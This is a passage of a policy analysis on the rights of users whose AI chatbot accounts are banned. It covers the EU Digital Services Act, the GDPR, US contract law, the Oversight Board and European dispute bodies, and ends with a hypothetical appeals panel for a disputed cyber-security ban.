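On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT and Reddit under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA). If Reddit closes an EU user's account over a post, the user can demand specific reasons, appeal for free through a process that can't be fully automated, and then take the dispute to an outside body. A user whose ChatGPT account is closed over a private conversation may have none of these rights, because they depend on the kind of service the company runs. ChatGPT users in Europe may do better under data protection law, but American users have less legal protection.

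### How the DSA's duties build up

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers intermediary services, which carry or store information for others. A service's duties depend on what it does and increase with its number of users. A company with several services must meet the duties that apply to each.

Under Article 14, every intermediary's terms must describe, in plain language, any restrictions on what users may submit and how the intermediary enforces them, including its use of algorithms and human review. The intermediary must tell users about significant changes to the terms, but it need not consult them or wait a set number of days. It must also enforce its restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for users' fundamental rights. Banning a user for a single ambiguous prompt would be hard to justify as proportionate.

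Two less prominent articles also apply to all intermediaries. Article 12 requires a contact channel that does not rely only on automated tools. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat interface as the channel for EU users and also gives an American toll-free telephone number. Article 15 requires all but small companies to publish yearly figures, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

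Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, must also give a statement of reasons under Article 17. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the statement must cover the facts relied on, any use of automation, which term the content broke and why, and how to challenge the decision. It is due by the time the restriction starts. It must also be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively, so the label "cyber abuse" alone would very probably not be enough.

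Article 17 covers suspensions, closures and similar restrictions, but not warnings, so it would not have helped the web designer horiyuko157. It also excludes deceptive bulk advertising and applies only when the company acts because of information the user provided. A ban for requesting malware meets that condition, because the user provided the request, but a ban for being under 18 or living in an unsupported country probably does not.

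Article 18 also requires hosting services to promptly report to the police any suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Some of OpenAI's referrals may therefore be compulsory in Europe, although the company presents them as a voluntary commitment.

Online platforms are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public at the users' request. Article 20 requires all but small platforms to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They must reverse unfounded decisions without undue delay and give reasons for the outcome, and qualified staff must supervise the process. *Goldberg* required a reviewer other than the person who made the first decision, but Article 20 doesn't, and it sets no deadline beyond "timely". The 180-day appeal period that OpenAI cited to one banned user would be slightly too short for a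 platform covered by Article 20, because six months is always at least 181 days.

Under Article 21, the user can then choose any dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. Users pay little or nothing, and if they win, the platform pays the body's fees and the users' reasonable expenses. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to accept the result. Users can go to court at any stage.

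Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services (Article 34), reduce them (Article 35) and pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37). In a public health or security emergency, the Commission can require them to take temporary measures (Article 36).

| Type of service | Main procedural duties | OpenAI services that fit |
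|---|---|---|
| Any intermediary | Clear terms, proportionate enforcement, yearly figures | ChatGPT search |
| Hosting service | Statement of reasons | Public custom GPTs and the developer forum; private chats are disputed |
| Online platform | Complaints not decided by software alone; outside dispute settlement | Public custom GPTs and the developer forum |
| Very large platform or search engine | Risk assessment, risk reduction, yearly audit | ChatGPT search |

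### What ChatGPT's designation adds

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" which responds to prompts "including by searching the web". ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to reach this tier, and it was far above the user threshold. OpenAI counted 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to the end of September. The additional duties start four months after OpenAI received notice of the decision, in January 2027 according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

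It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use the chat interface, which does not always search the web. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system" of its search engine. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, asking ChatGPT for the names of local election candidates should be covered, but talking with it about whom to vote for may not be. When that article appeared in early September, the Commission had not published the full decision.

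Even a broad reading would not give a banned user reasons or an appeal. Articles 34 to 37 name both very large search engines and very large platforms, as does the part of Article 14 that requires a short summary of the terms. Article 17 is addressed to hosting services, and Articles 20 and 21 to online platforms, with no mention of search engines. A very large search engine must therefore undergo audits but does not have to offer appeals. Reddit and Roblox have to offer appeals because they are platforms, which Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) describes as services where users create and share content publicly.

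The designation may still help banned users indirectly. OpenAI has to assess risks to fundamental rights, including free expression and non-discrimination, and consider how its moderation systems and the enforcement of its terms affect those risks. It would have to look for and reduce problems such as a classifier that wrongly flags speakers of one language ten times as often as everyone else. Evelyn Douek has argued for this kind of oversight, but it does not restore individual users' accounts.

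The auditor may also have to decide which of OpenAI's services Articles 17 and 20 of the DSA cover, because the designation leaves that question open and the yearly audit covers all the DSA's due diligence duties, including those two articles. The auditing firm can't have sold OpenAI other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. If its opinion is anything short of positive, OpenAI has a month to explain in writing how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. The maximum fine for breaching the DSA is 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue.

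### Whether OpenAI hosts its users' chats

A banned user's right to reasons depends on whether ChatGPT is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse argue in *Between search and platform* (2026) that it is. The user supplies the prompt, and ChatGPT stores it so that the conversation can continue and the user can return to it later. They infer that the user has requested this storage, because the service would not work properly without it. They add that the DSA expressly requires a "direct request" only for publishing information, which suggests that an indirect request is enough for storing it.

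Others disagree. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an article by Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who think people use prompts to ask for information rather than provide it, and that the model writes the text. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the DSA's three categories (carrying, caching and hosting).

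Lorente and Gardhouse have the better argument about saved conversations. ChatGPT keeps a history that users can search, reopen and share, much as an email service keeps their messages. Their argument is weaker for temporary chats. OpenAI keeps these for 30 days, but a user who chooses a temporary chat is asking the company not to save it. The definition therefore seems to give two people banned for the same prompt different rights because one of them had changed a privacy setting, which would be an odd result.

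The Next Web raises a different worry about treating a chatbot as a platform. Hosting services are not liable for users' illegal content until they know about it, and OpenAI might claim the same protection for what ChatGPT writes. That risk seems manageable because the protection covers information provided by users, and the DSA's preamble excludes information that comes from the provider itself. A court could therefore hold that OpenAI hosts users' prompts, and must give reasons when it bans someone over them, without shielding it from liability for ChatGPT's answers. Lorente and Gardhouse likewise accept that the model's outputs are not hosted content.

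If OpenAI does host private chats, users get reasons but no right to an appeal, because OpenAI does not publish the chats. Lorente and Gardhouse think even a chat shared by link is not available to the public in the DSA's sense, as long as nobody can find it through a public gallery or search.

Yet OpenAI tells European users in its report for 2025 that they may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, and it mentions outside dispute settlement under Article 21. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that the report also covers two services that look like platforms because they show users' work to the public. One is a catalogue of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish, and the other is a forum where developers post messages. OpenAI could argue that the DSA exempts the catalogue as a minor feature of ChatGPT, but that is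 hard to argue for a catalogue with its own leaderboard.

The right to appeal is therefore clearest when OpenAI removes a GPT that someone has published. It is less clear when OpenAI closes an account over a private chat and the user's public GPTs disappear with it. One subscriber reported losing an account with more than 30 custom GPTs. If that person lives in the EU and had published some of them, they could argue that OpenAI closed a platform account and must hear their complaint. OpenAI could reply that the DSA applies separately to each service and that the reason for the ban had nothing to do with the GPT catalogue. The user's argument seems fairer, since they lost their published GPTs as well as the chat service, but the DSA's text does not settle the matter.

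The result can also depend on whether a chatbot is part of a social network. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source as saying that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of one, as xAI's chatbot Grok is. Someone banned from X for what they asked Grok might therefore have a stronger right to appeal than someone banned from ChatGPT for the same question.

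### Businesses and the API

Companies that build on a model usually reach it through an API, which lets their software send requests directly. The DSA protects businesses as well as individuals. But an API that takes in a request, returns an answer and keeps a copy only to check for abuse is not storing anything at the customer's request. A customer that has uploaded files for the model to consult has a better case that the service is hosting. The DSA lists cloud computing as an example of hosting, and under its preamble, classification depends on a service's technical functions, assessed case by case.

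At best, an API customer could claim a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the DSA. It almost certainly could not claim an appeal, because the DSA does not treat cloud services as platforms when they serve as infrastructure for someone else's app. OpenAI's 2025 report does not list the API among the services it covers. A small software firm whose product stops working when OpenAI suspends its API access may therefore have fewer rights under the DSA than a hobbyist with a published GPT.

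Contract law reinforces the difference. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover ChatGPT for individuals, let the company suspend a user for a breach only if it concludes, "acting reasonably and objectively", that the breach occurred. OpenAI also promises, with exceptions, to make reasonable efforts to warn users before closing their accounts so that they can export their data. Consumers can sue in their local courts under local law. Separate business terms cover the API and ChatGPT Enterprise.

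An addendum takes much of this away from people who use an ordinary account for work. It caps OpenAI's liability, applies California law and sends all claims to courts in San Francisco. Suppose the freelance security tester lives in Hamburg and OpenAI suspends her personal subscription. She can sue in Hamburg if she used it to plan a holiday, but may have to sue in San Francisco if she used it for a client, and many freelancers use one account for both.

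The terms also referred consumers to the EU's Online Dispute Resolution platform, and a September 2026 copy still did, although the EU had closed the platform in July 2025.

The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation was written specifically for businesses that depend on a platform. It requires online marketplaces and app stores to give a business reasons when they suspend it. To stop serving a business entirely, they must normally give reasons 30 days in advance, but this notice period does not apply after repeated breaches. The business must also have a chance to clarify the facts through the platform's complaints process. Small platforms do not have to run one.

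These terms are better than the DSA's, but they apply only to services that help businesses make offers to consumers, which an API does not do. They might cover a shop that sells goods inside a chatbot or a developer who offers an app there. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, mainly because newer laws, including the DSA, overlap with much of it. But Article 17 of the DSA lets a company give its reasons at the moment it closes an account, so repeal could take away the month that a business now gets to move its customers elsewhere.

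### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, so it covers ChatGPT whether the service is classed as a search engine or a platform. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of their data, normally within a month. People keep this right after the provider closes their account, which matters for the OpenAI user who found that the company's privacy portal offered no export for a deactivated account.

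Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract, but it must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. When a decision is fully automated and its effect is serious enough, the two articles together come close to providing the reasons and appeal that the DSA does not give most ChatGPT users.

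Companies often answer that an employee was involved. Uber did so when drivers in Britain and Portugal challenged the closure of their accounts for suspected fraud, and a Dutch court accepted this in 2021. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. In a parallel case about the ride-hailing company Ola, it ordered explanations of automated fraud scores and of deductions from drivers' pay. The court also ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding this information altogether. Later that year, a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not explained enough.

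An AI provider that has staff click "confirm" on thousands of bans a day could fail the same test. OpenAI would be more likely to pass with its bans for violence, because trained staff review them.

Driving for Uber is a livelihood, so the effect on the drivers was obviously significant. A temporary restriction can also have a significant effect. In October 2023, X made the Dutch researcher Danny Mekić's account harder to find, without telling him, after its systems misread a post about an EU proposal on child abuse material. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that this was an automated decision that significantly affected Mekić, who used the account professionally, and that X had to explain it. If making an account harder to find for a couple of weeks is significant, permanently closing an account that someone needs for work should be too. A casual user with an easy substitute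 would have a weaker claim.

In a separate judgment that month, the same court found that X had broken the DSA by failing to give Mekić a proper statement of reasons or an effective way to contact it. It also held that a term allowing X to restrict access at any time and for any reason was unfair to consumers and did not bind him. Anthropic reserves a similar right to end a paid subscription, and a European court might treat it the same way. Mekić's compensation was €1.87, for the part of his paid subscription that X had not delivered. Few people would go to court for that amount, so enforcement of these rights will mostly depend on determined claimants, unions and regulators.

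In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people subject to an automated credit check are entitled to an understandable account of how their data was actually used to reach the result. The case involved an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court said that a complex formula would not be enough, but that an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

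Under this approach, OpenAI could tell the tester in Hamburg that it would not have suspended her if the conversation had shown that the website owner had given permission. If even that explanation would expose a detection method, a regulator could check the secret part for her.

However, the GDPR protects people, not companies, so Belo could not have used it to find out why Anthropic had cut off its staff, although individual employees might have asked for their own data. It also gives people a right to contest a decision but doesn't guarantee that the decision will be reversed. The Commission's proposed November 2025 package, which would repeal the platform-to-business regulation, would also let companies refuse requests from people who abuse their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might use such a rule against a banned user who mainly wants the account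 back.

### American contract and consumer law

In the United States, a banned user mostly has to rely on the contract, which the provider wrote. Meghan Murphy, a Canadian journalist, sued Twitter after it banned her in 2018 over posts about transgender people. She argued that Twitter had changed its rules without the notice it had promised and then applied the new rules to earlier posts. A California appeals court rejected her claims in 2021, partly because Twitter had reserved the right to suspend accounts for any reason and partly because of Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many lawsuits over their handling of other people's content. It is uncertain how far Section 230 protects an AI provider that bans someone over a prompt, but a provider can make the contractual argument either way.

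Providers have more difficulty avoiding liability for specific promises. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman said a Yahoo employee had promised to remove fake profiles that her former boyfriend had made of her, and that the company then did nothing for about two months. Despite Section 230, a federal appeals court let her pursue a claim based on the promise. By the same logic, an AI user might have a claim if support staff promised to restore an account and the user was harmed by relying on the promise.

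Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken promises. If a provider advertised that a person reviews every appeal but software rejected them all, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. Companies can avoid this risk by being vague, since one that says only that it "may reassess" a decision has promised almost nothing. Users can't sue under the federal statute themselves, but some state consumer laws let them sue if they lost money.

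In February 2025, the FTC opened a public inquiry into what it called censorship by technology platforms. It asked people whether companies had banned them or limited their access because of their speech or affiliations, and it sought information about confusing procedures and the lack of appeals. Its definition of platforms included ride-sharing and other internet services, so it could also cover an AI company. The inquiry only collected information and did not require anyone to explain a ban or restore an account.

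The Texas and Florida laws at issue in *Moody* do try to create such duties. The Texas law requires very large social media platforms to give explanations and to decide most appeals within 14 days, not counting weekends. It covers services that people use mainly to post things for other users, which leaves out private conversations with a chatbot. Florida's law requires written notice, with a thorough rationale, within seven days of a ban. It defines a social media platform broadly enough to include search engines and some software providers, so a large AI company might qualify. Whether Florida can enforce the duty remains open.

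California's privacy rules on automated decisions resemble the GDPR more closely. From January 2027, businesses that use software to make significant decisions about people must give them notice and, on request, an explanation. The rules define significant decisions by a list covering lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. The list would probably have covered Uber's drivers, but it does not include the loss of a chatbot account, even for someone who needs it to earn a living.

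### Frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the developers of the most powerful models. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on using it, and a way for people to contact them. That gives users some notice of the rules. SB 53 does not require the developer to answer anyone who makes contact, give reasons for a suspension or hear an appeal. Employees get more under the law, since a large developer must let them report serious dangers anonymously and give them monthly updates on its response.

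New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law gives banned users no right to reasons or an appeal, and a wrongful ban does not count as a critical safety incident.

The leading federal bills have a similar focus. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator with the power to have models tested and to block dangerous ones. None of the main provisions the article describes deals with users' accounts. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third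 parties, which could include an AI agent breaking into someone's computer. That liability would not help a user whom the developer wrongly banned for hacking.

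## Oversight boards and outside dispute bodies

A company can set up an outside appeal for banned users even where the law gives them none. In 2018, Facebook (now Meta) announced that an independent Oversight Board would be able to overrule some of its decisions about posts, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. In the EU, the DSA has since led to a second kind of outside review, by certified dispute bodies that take far more cases but whose decisions do not bind the companies.

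### How the Oversight Board works

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back because it dislikes a decision. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, also lists members' fixed terms and the Board's own leadership among the protections for members' independence. But Meta can decline to add money when the trust runs low.

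Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs, who then picked the other founding members together with the company. Since then, the Board has found its own candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them. The bylaws provide for three to five co-chairs, who supervise the Board's affairs (Oversight Board, 2025). By July 2026, the Board had 20 members from around the world (Oversight Board, 2026).

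A user must exhaust Meta's own appeals before going to the Oversight Board, and Meta can also refer cases. According to the Board's *Public Comments Portal*, the Board gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. The Board is therefore unlikely to choose the case of someone who lost a post to an obvious, one-off mistake.

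A panel of five members usually considers each case, using Meta's answers to its questions, the user's statement and public comments. A majority of the whole Board must approve the result. The members assess whether Meta followed its own rules, its stated values and its human rights commitments. This test goes further than Suzor's minimum, which only requires a platform to follow its own rules, because the Board can also fault the rule itself.

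Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decision on a post unless doing so could break the law, according to the Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). Meta must also respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it can refuse to follow them.

Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, had threatened opponents in a Facebook video. Meta's Oversight Board ruled that the video should come down and called for a six-month suspension of his accounts. Engadget's *Meta declines Oversight Board recommendation to suspend Cambodia’s former Prime Minister* reports that Meta removed the video, as it had to, but declined to suspend the accounts. The Board's binding power covered the post but not the account, whereas an AI user has more need of binding review of account decisions.

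### One appeal in 8,600

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and 65 decisions, or one decision for about every 8,600 appeals. The ratio is approximate because some decisions cover several posts and some concern appeals from the previous year.

The Board settled fewer than 65 disputes, because 31 of its 65 decisions that year were summary decisions. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines these as analyses of cases in which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected them. Meta therefore conceded that it had been wrong in at least 48 per cent of the year's decisions. This share is weak evidence of Meta's general error rate, because the Board does not pick cases at random, but it suggests that many mistakes become obvious once someone at the company has a reason to look again.

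The Board's defenders would say that its recommendations matter more than its rulings, since one good change to a rule can help millions of people. At the Board's suggestion, Meta began letting people explain their posts when appealing against a removal for hate speech. In February 2024 it received more than 7 million such appeals, and 80 per cent of the people appealing added an explanation. Meta also followed the Board's suggestion to let first-time offenders avoid a penalty for less serious violations by completing a short exercise about the rule.

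The share of the Oversight Board's recommendations that Meta has carried out depends on what counts as implementation. The Board's review of its first five years puts it at 75 per cent of more than 300. In the Board's annual report, published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 of 317 recommendations and partly implemented 47, or 34 per cent in total. Most of the difference comes from work in progress and from changes that Meta reported without publishing evidence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses a still looser measure, counting recommendations that the company has committed to implement or explore, which make up 80 per cent of the 326 it had answered by the end of 2025.

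### Who controls the money

According to the annual report, Meta contributed $30 million in 2024, enough to keep the Board running through 2027. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) instead describes the contribution as at least $30 million a year for three years. If the Board spent $30 million in 2024, it spent roughly $460,000 per decision, though the money also paid for policy advice and research.

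In May 2026, Oversight Board co-chair Paolo Carozza announced that Meta had agreed to fund the Board through 2028. His announcement, *META REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO OVERSIGHT BOARD WITH ADDITIONAL FUNDING*, does not give the amount. Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reports that Meta had transferred only half of a smaller portion set aside for 2028 while the two sides discussed the Board's future. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta cut the budget significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts and told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta's case referrals to the Board had also slowed.

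As its designers intended, the trust prevents Meta from reclaiming the money to punish a ruling, but it does not protect the Board if Meta waits for the money to run out. Members who want the Board to survive have a reason not to antagonise Meta too much as each renewal approaches, even if none of them ever acts on it. A longer endowment would weaken that pressure, as would a fund shared by several companies, provided that no single company could close the Board by leaving.

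### The rule changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. These were among the biggest changes to Meta's rules since the Board began work, and the Board did not help make them. Fortune (2025) reports that Michael McConnell, a Board co-chair, told an interviewer that the revision of one standard "came as a surprise to us". A few days earlier, McConnell and three colleagues had signed a statement welcoming changes that would increase trust and free speech.

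The Board formally responded on 23 April, about 15 weeks after the new rules took effect, in decisions on individual cases. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and urged the company to assess their possible harm.

Meta broke no promise to the Board by rewriting its rules without consultation, because it had agreed only to obey rulings on posts and to answer recommendations. An outside body that gets involved only after a dispute has arisen can only criticize a bad rule, so it cannot replace consultation on the draft. Still, the Board's criticism was specific, and Meta could not stop the members from publishing it even though it was paying them. Users of Claude or ChatGPT have no comparable body to object on their behalf when a usage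 policy changes.

### The first review of an account ban

For more than five years, the Oversight Board could not review account bans, the decision that users complained about most. Its charter and bylaws still do not let people appeal to it when Meta closes their accounts, so the Australian beautician and the Juneteenth organiser whom Meta wrongly banned could not have taken their cases to it. In 2025, however, Meta referred one ban to the Board as a pilot, and the Board ruled on it in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* on 4 June 2026.

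The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts put a bullseye over the face of a female journalist. Meta did not act on either until the journalist complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, it removed a different post that insulted her. After the second, it found the threats and permanently disabled the account.

The Board upheld the ban because of the threats but found several problems with how Meta bans people. Meta stated on one page that a 30-day restriction could follow five strikes, and on another that it could follow ten. Instagram's only intermediate penalty was a temporary ban on live broadcasts, which people with fewer than 1,000 followers already could not make. This account had received that penalty ten times. The Board thought a temporary ban on posting would be a more sensible step before closing an account.

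More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms, mostly from people who did not understand why they had been banned or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others described appeals that failed within moments. The Board responded with principles for the whole industry, under which companies should give detailed reasons, let users explain themselves in writing and keep the reasons available to people who can no longer log in. Companies should also publish separate figures for accounts they close after a single violation and after repeated violations. The Board does not consider an appeal effective if it runs the same evidence through the same automated process.

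Those principles would suit AI providers with little change. The Board's procedure was less satisfactory. It received a statement from the journalist but none from the banned man. It reasonably withheld some facts to protect the journalist, but this made the ruling harder to check. SMEX (2026), a digital rights group based in Beirut, had already complained that the announcement of the case did not describe the posts well enough for outsiders to judge whether they broke Meta's rules.

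The Board also relied partly on information from the journalist that Meta might not have had when it should have removed the posts. *Chenery* would have barred an American court from using such information to uphold an agency's decision. The information probably made no difference here, since the bullseye posts were enough on their own. In a closer case, a banned user could lose because of evidence that the company never considered and the user never saw.

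The Board made no formal recommendations in the pilot, though it expects to make some in later account cases. So far, it has reviewed only one ban, which Meta chose to send it.

### Europe's dispute bodies

Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, is the most prominent dispute body certified under Article 21 of the DSA. The Oversight Board's trust helped pay to set it up, and the centre now charges platforms a fee for each case.

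Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). A third of them fell within its scope, and it issued more than 1,500 decisions. About 15 per cent of disputes got a decision in that period, more than a thousand times the Oversight Board's rate. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, over half of them eligible. The Centre received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025.

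Where the Centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. It disagreed in 63 per cent of cases where someone wanted a post taken down and 52 per cent where someone wanted a post restored. The restoration cases are the closer comparison for a banned AI user. As with Anthropic's overturn rate, these figures don't show how often the platforms are wrong overall. But a company whose internal reviewers had already caught most of the clear mistakes would not expect to lose half of the remaining cases.

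Appeals Centre Europe said in its first report that more than three-quarters of its rulings had overturned the platform's decision. According to a press release from the Centre, these include cases in which the platform never sent the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. A default ruling is a sensible penalty for a company that will not co-operate, but it is not evidence that the post was harmless.

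These percentages don't measure whether platforms complied with the decisions. Platforms don't have to comply, so a user can win at Appeals Centre Europe and still find the post missing. The Centre has described platforms' co-operation as "mixed". Platforms should have to publish the share of cases won by users in which they reversed their original decision, because that figure matters most to those users.

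The Centre's funding creates a different incentive from the Oversight Board's. Users choose the dispute body and platforms pay it, so a body that often sides with users may attract more business. A body that depended on a platform's goodwill would have the opposite incentive. Certification helps counter both incentives because a regulator can withdraw it. A simpler precaution would be to assign cases at random among the certified bodies, but users could then no longer choose.

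### Whom users trust to decide

Companies might also prefer an expert panel because users may accept its decisions more readily. Christina Pan and colleagues tested this in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022). They showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly varied who had supposedly made each one: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of ordinary users. Each participant saw all four processes, so the researchers could compare the same person's reactions to them.

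People rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although the researchers had reason to expect juries to do best because they are independent and representative. The study did not report that expert panels had the same advantage over contractors. Participants' agreement with the outcome mattered more than who made the decision, so someone who thought a post should stay up was unlikely to see its removal as legitimate just because experts had removed it.

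The participants judged other people's posts from a short description. A freelancer who has lost a week's income may care more about who made the decision, or only about getting the account back. The experiment also measured acceptance, which people can give to a panel that doesn't deserve it. The results give an AI provider a modest reason to use experts, and a strong reason not to expect them to placate people who lose.

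### The Board's approach to AI companies

The Oversight Board has spent much of the past year offering its services to AI companies. In Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*, Carozza described "really preliminary" conversations with other firms and said generative AI had prompted the new interest. Early in 2026, Board member Suzanne Nossel criticised Anthropic's constitution for Claude in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. In May, the Board asked for views on how to govern chatbots for teenagers. In July, it published tests of ten models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and warned that leading models might be restricting free expression.

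Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board by then. The Board kept trying to interest companies. Some of its members argued in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* that Anthropic could do more to govern itself. On 1 October, the Board addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

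The Oversight Board needs Meta's consent as well as willing AI companies. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that Meta has not agreed to let the Board work with others, although it readily accepted changes to the Board's governing documents when the trust wanted to fund the European dispute body. Meta can therefore delay the search for other income by the Board that supervises it. Platformer's sources said the trust could break with Meta and create a new body for other technology companies.

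AI companies have been more willing to discuss outside scrutiny of their models. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The signatories want evaluators who keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and never accept payment that depends on their findings. Such evaluators would examine a company's safeguards and would not decide whether to restore a customer's account, but the same conditions on independence would suit people who made those decisions.

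### From public posts to private prompts

When the Oversight Board takes a case about a post, the public can usually comment on the post, for example by explaining a slang term or a local joke. Prompts are private, and publishing one could expose a client's secrets or a user's illness. A panel reviewing AI appeals could invite general comments on topics such as how companies authorise security tests, but it could not ask the public to judge the conversation. The panel would also need the user's permission to read the conversation, which the user could give by filing the appeal.

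Some of the evidence would be dangerous to circulate even within the panel. A file about a suspected cyberattack might contain working exploit code, and one about biology might contain more dangerous material. Either file could also reveal how the provider detects abuse. Meta's Oversight Board already keeps some facts out of its published decisions, but the posts its members review do not normally contain instructions for making weapons.

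Disputes over cyber bans also raise different questions from the Board's cases. Much of the Board's work is weighing free expression against safety, and its members include lawyers and former politicians used to arguing about that. A typical dispute over a cyber ban depends on a fact that nobody can see in the conversation, such as whether a website's owner gave permission. A panel hearing these disputes needs a security engineer more than a constitutional lawyer, and it needs someone willing to call people to check such facts.

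The harm from a wrong ban is mostly lost access, and it grows with every day of waiting. Meta's Oversight Board ruled on the Instagram ban at least five months after Meta imposed it. For a freelancer, even a well-reasoned judgment would come too late to help after five months. An AI panel should therefore be able to bind the company, as the Board can, and be open to ordinary cases, as the European bodies are, but it should decide faster than the Board.

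### A disputed cyber ban before an outside panel

Suppose Anthropic has agreed to obey an outside panel, and the freelance security tester has lost her internal appeal. Anthropic's reviewer called the furniture retailer's main number, and the person who answered had never heard of a security test. The tester says the reviewer asked the wrong person. Anthropic has kept a second reason confidential: her account shares a payment card with an account it closed for building ransomware.

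Three people hear the case: a security engineer, a lawyer who chairs the panel, and someone who has represented users. Anthropic pays into a fund at the start of each year, and the panel members receive the same fee whoever wins. Until they decide, she can download her files and use Claude for anything except security tasks, which keeps most of her business running without helping a possible attacker.

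Anthropic must hand over the whole file within two working days. The panel then divides it.

| Material | The tester | The panel |
|---|---|---|
| Her prompts, the rule and Anthropic's reasons | Sees all of it | Sees all of it |
| Note of the call to the retailer | Sees all of it | Sees all of it |
| Any exploit code that Claude wrote | Gets a description | Only the engineer opens it, on an isolated computer |
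| Link to the closed account | Gets a summary | Sees all of it |
| Classifier's score and threshold | Not told | Sees them after forming a first view |
| Classifier's code | Not told | Does not need it |

The summary of the link is the hardest part. British courts have faced a similar problem with secret intelligence. They let a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, see the secret material and argue for the person affected, but the advocate generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. In 2009, the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must still be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

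The panel could adopt the same minimum and refuse to uphold a ban based on an allegation unless the user had been told its substance. The tester learns that her account appears to share payment details with one that Anthropic closed for malware, but not the other account's name or how Anthropic noticed the link. She replies that she paid with a card belonging to the shared office where she works, and sends the office manager's contact details. An advocate who has seen the full file confirms that the card belongs to the office and that other tenants used it too, so the shared payment details are now very weak evidence against her.

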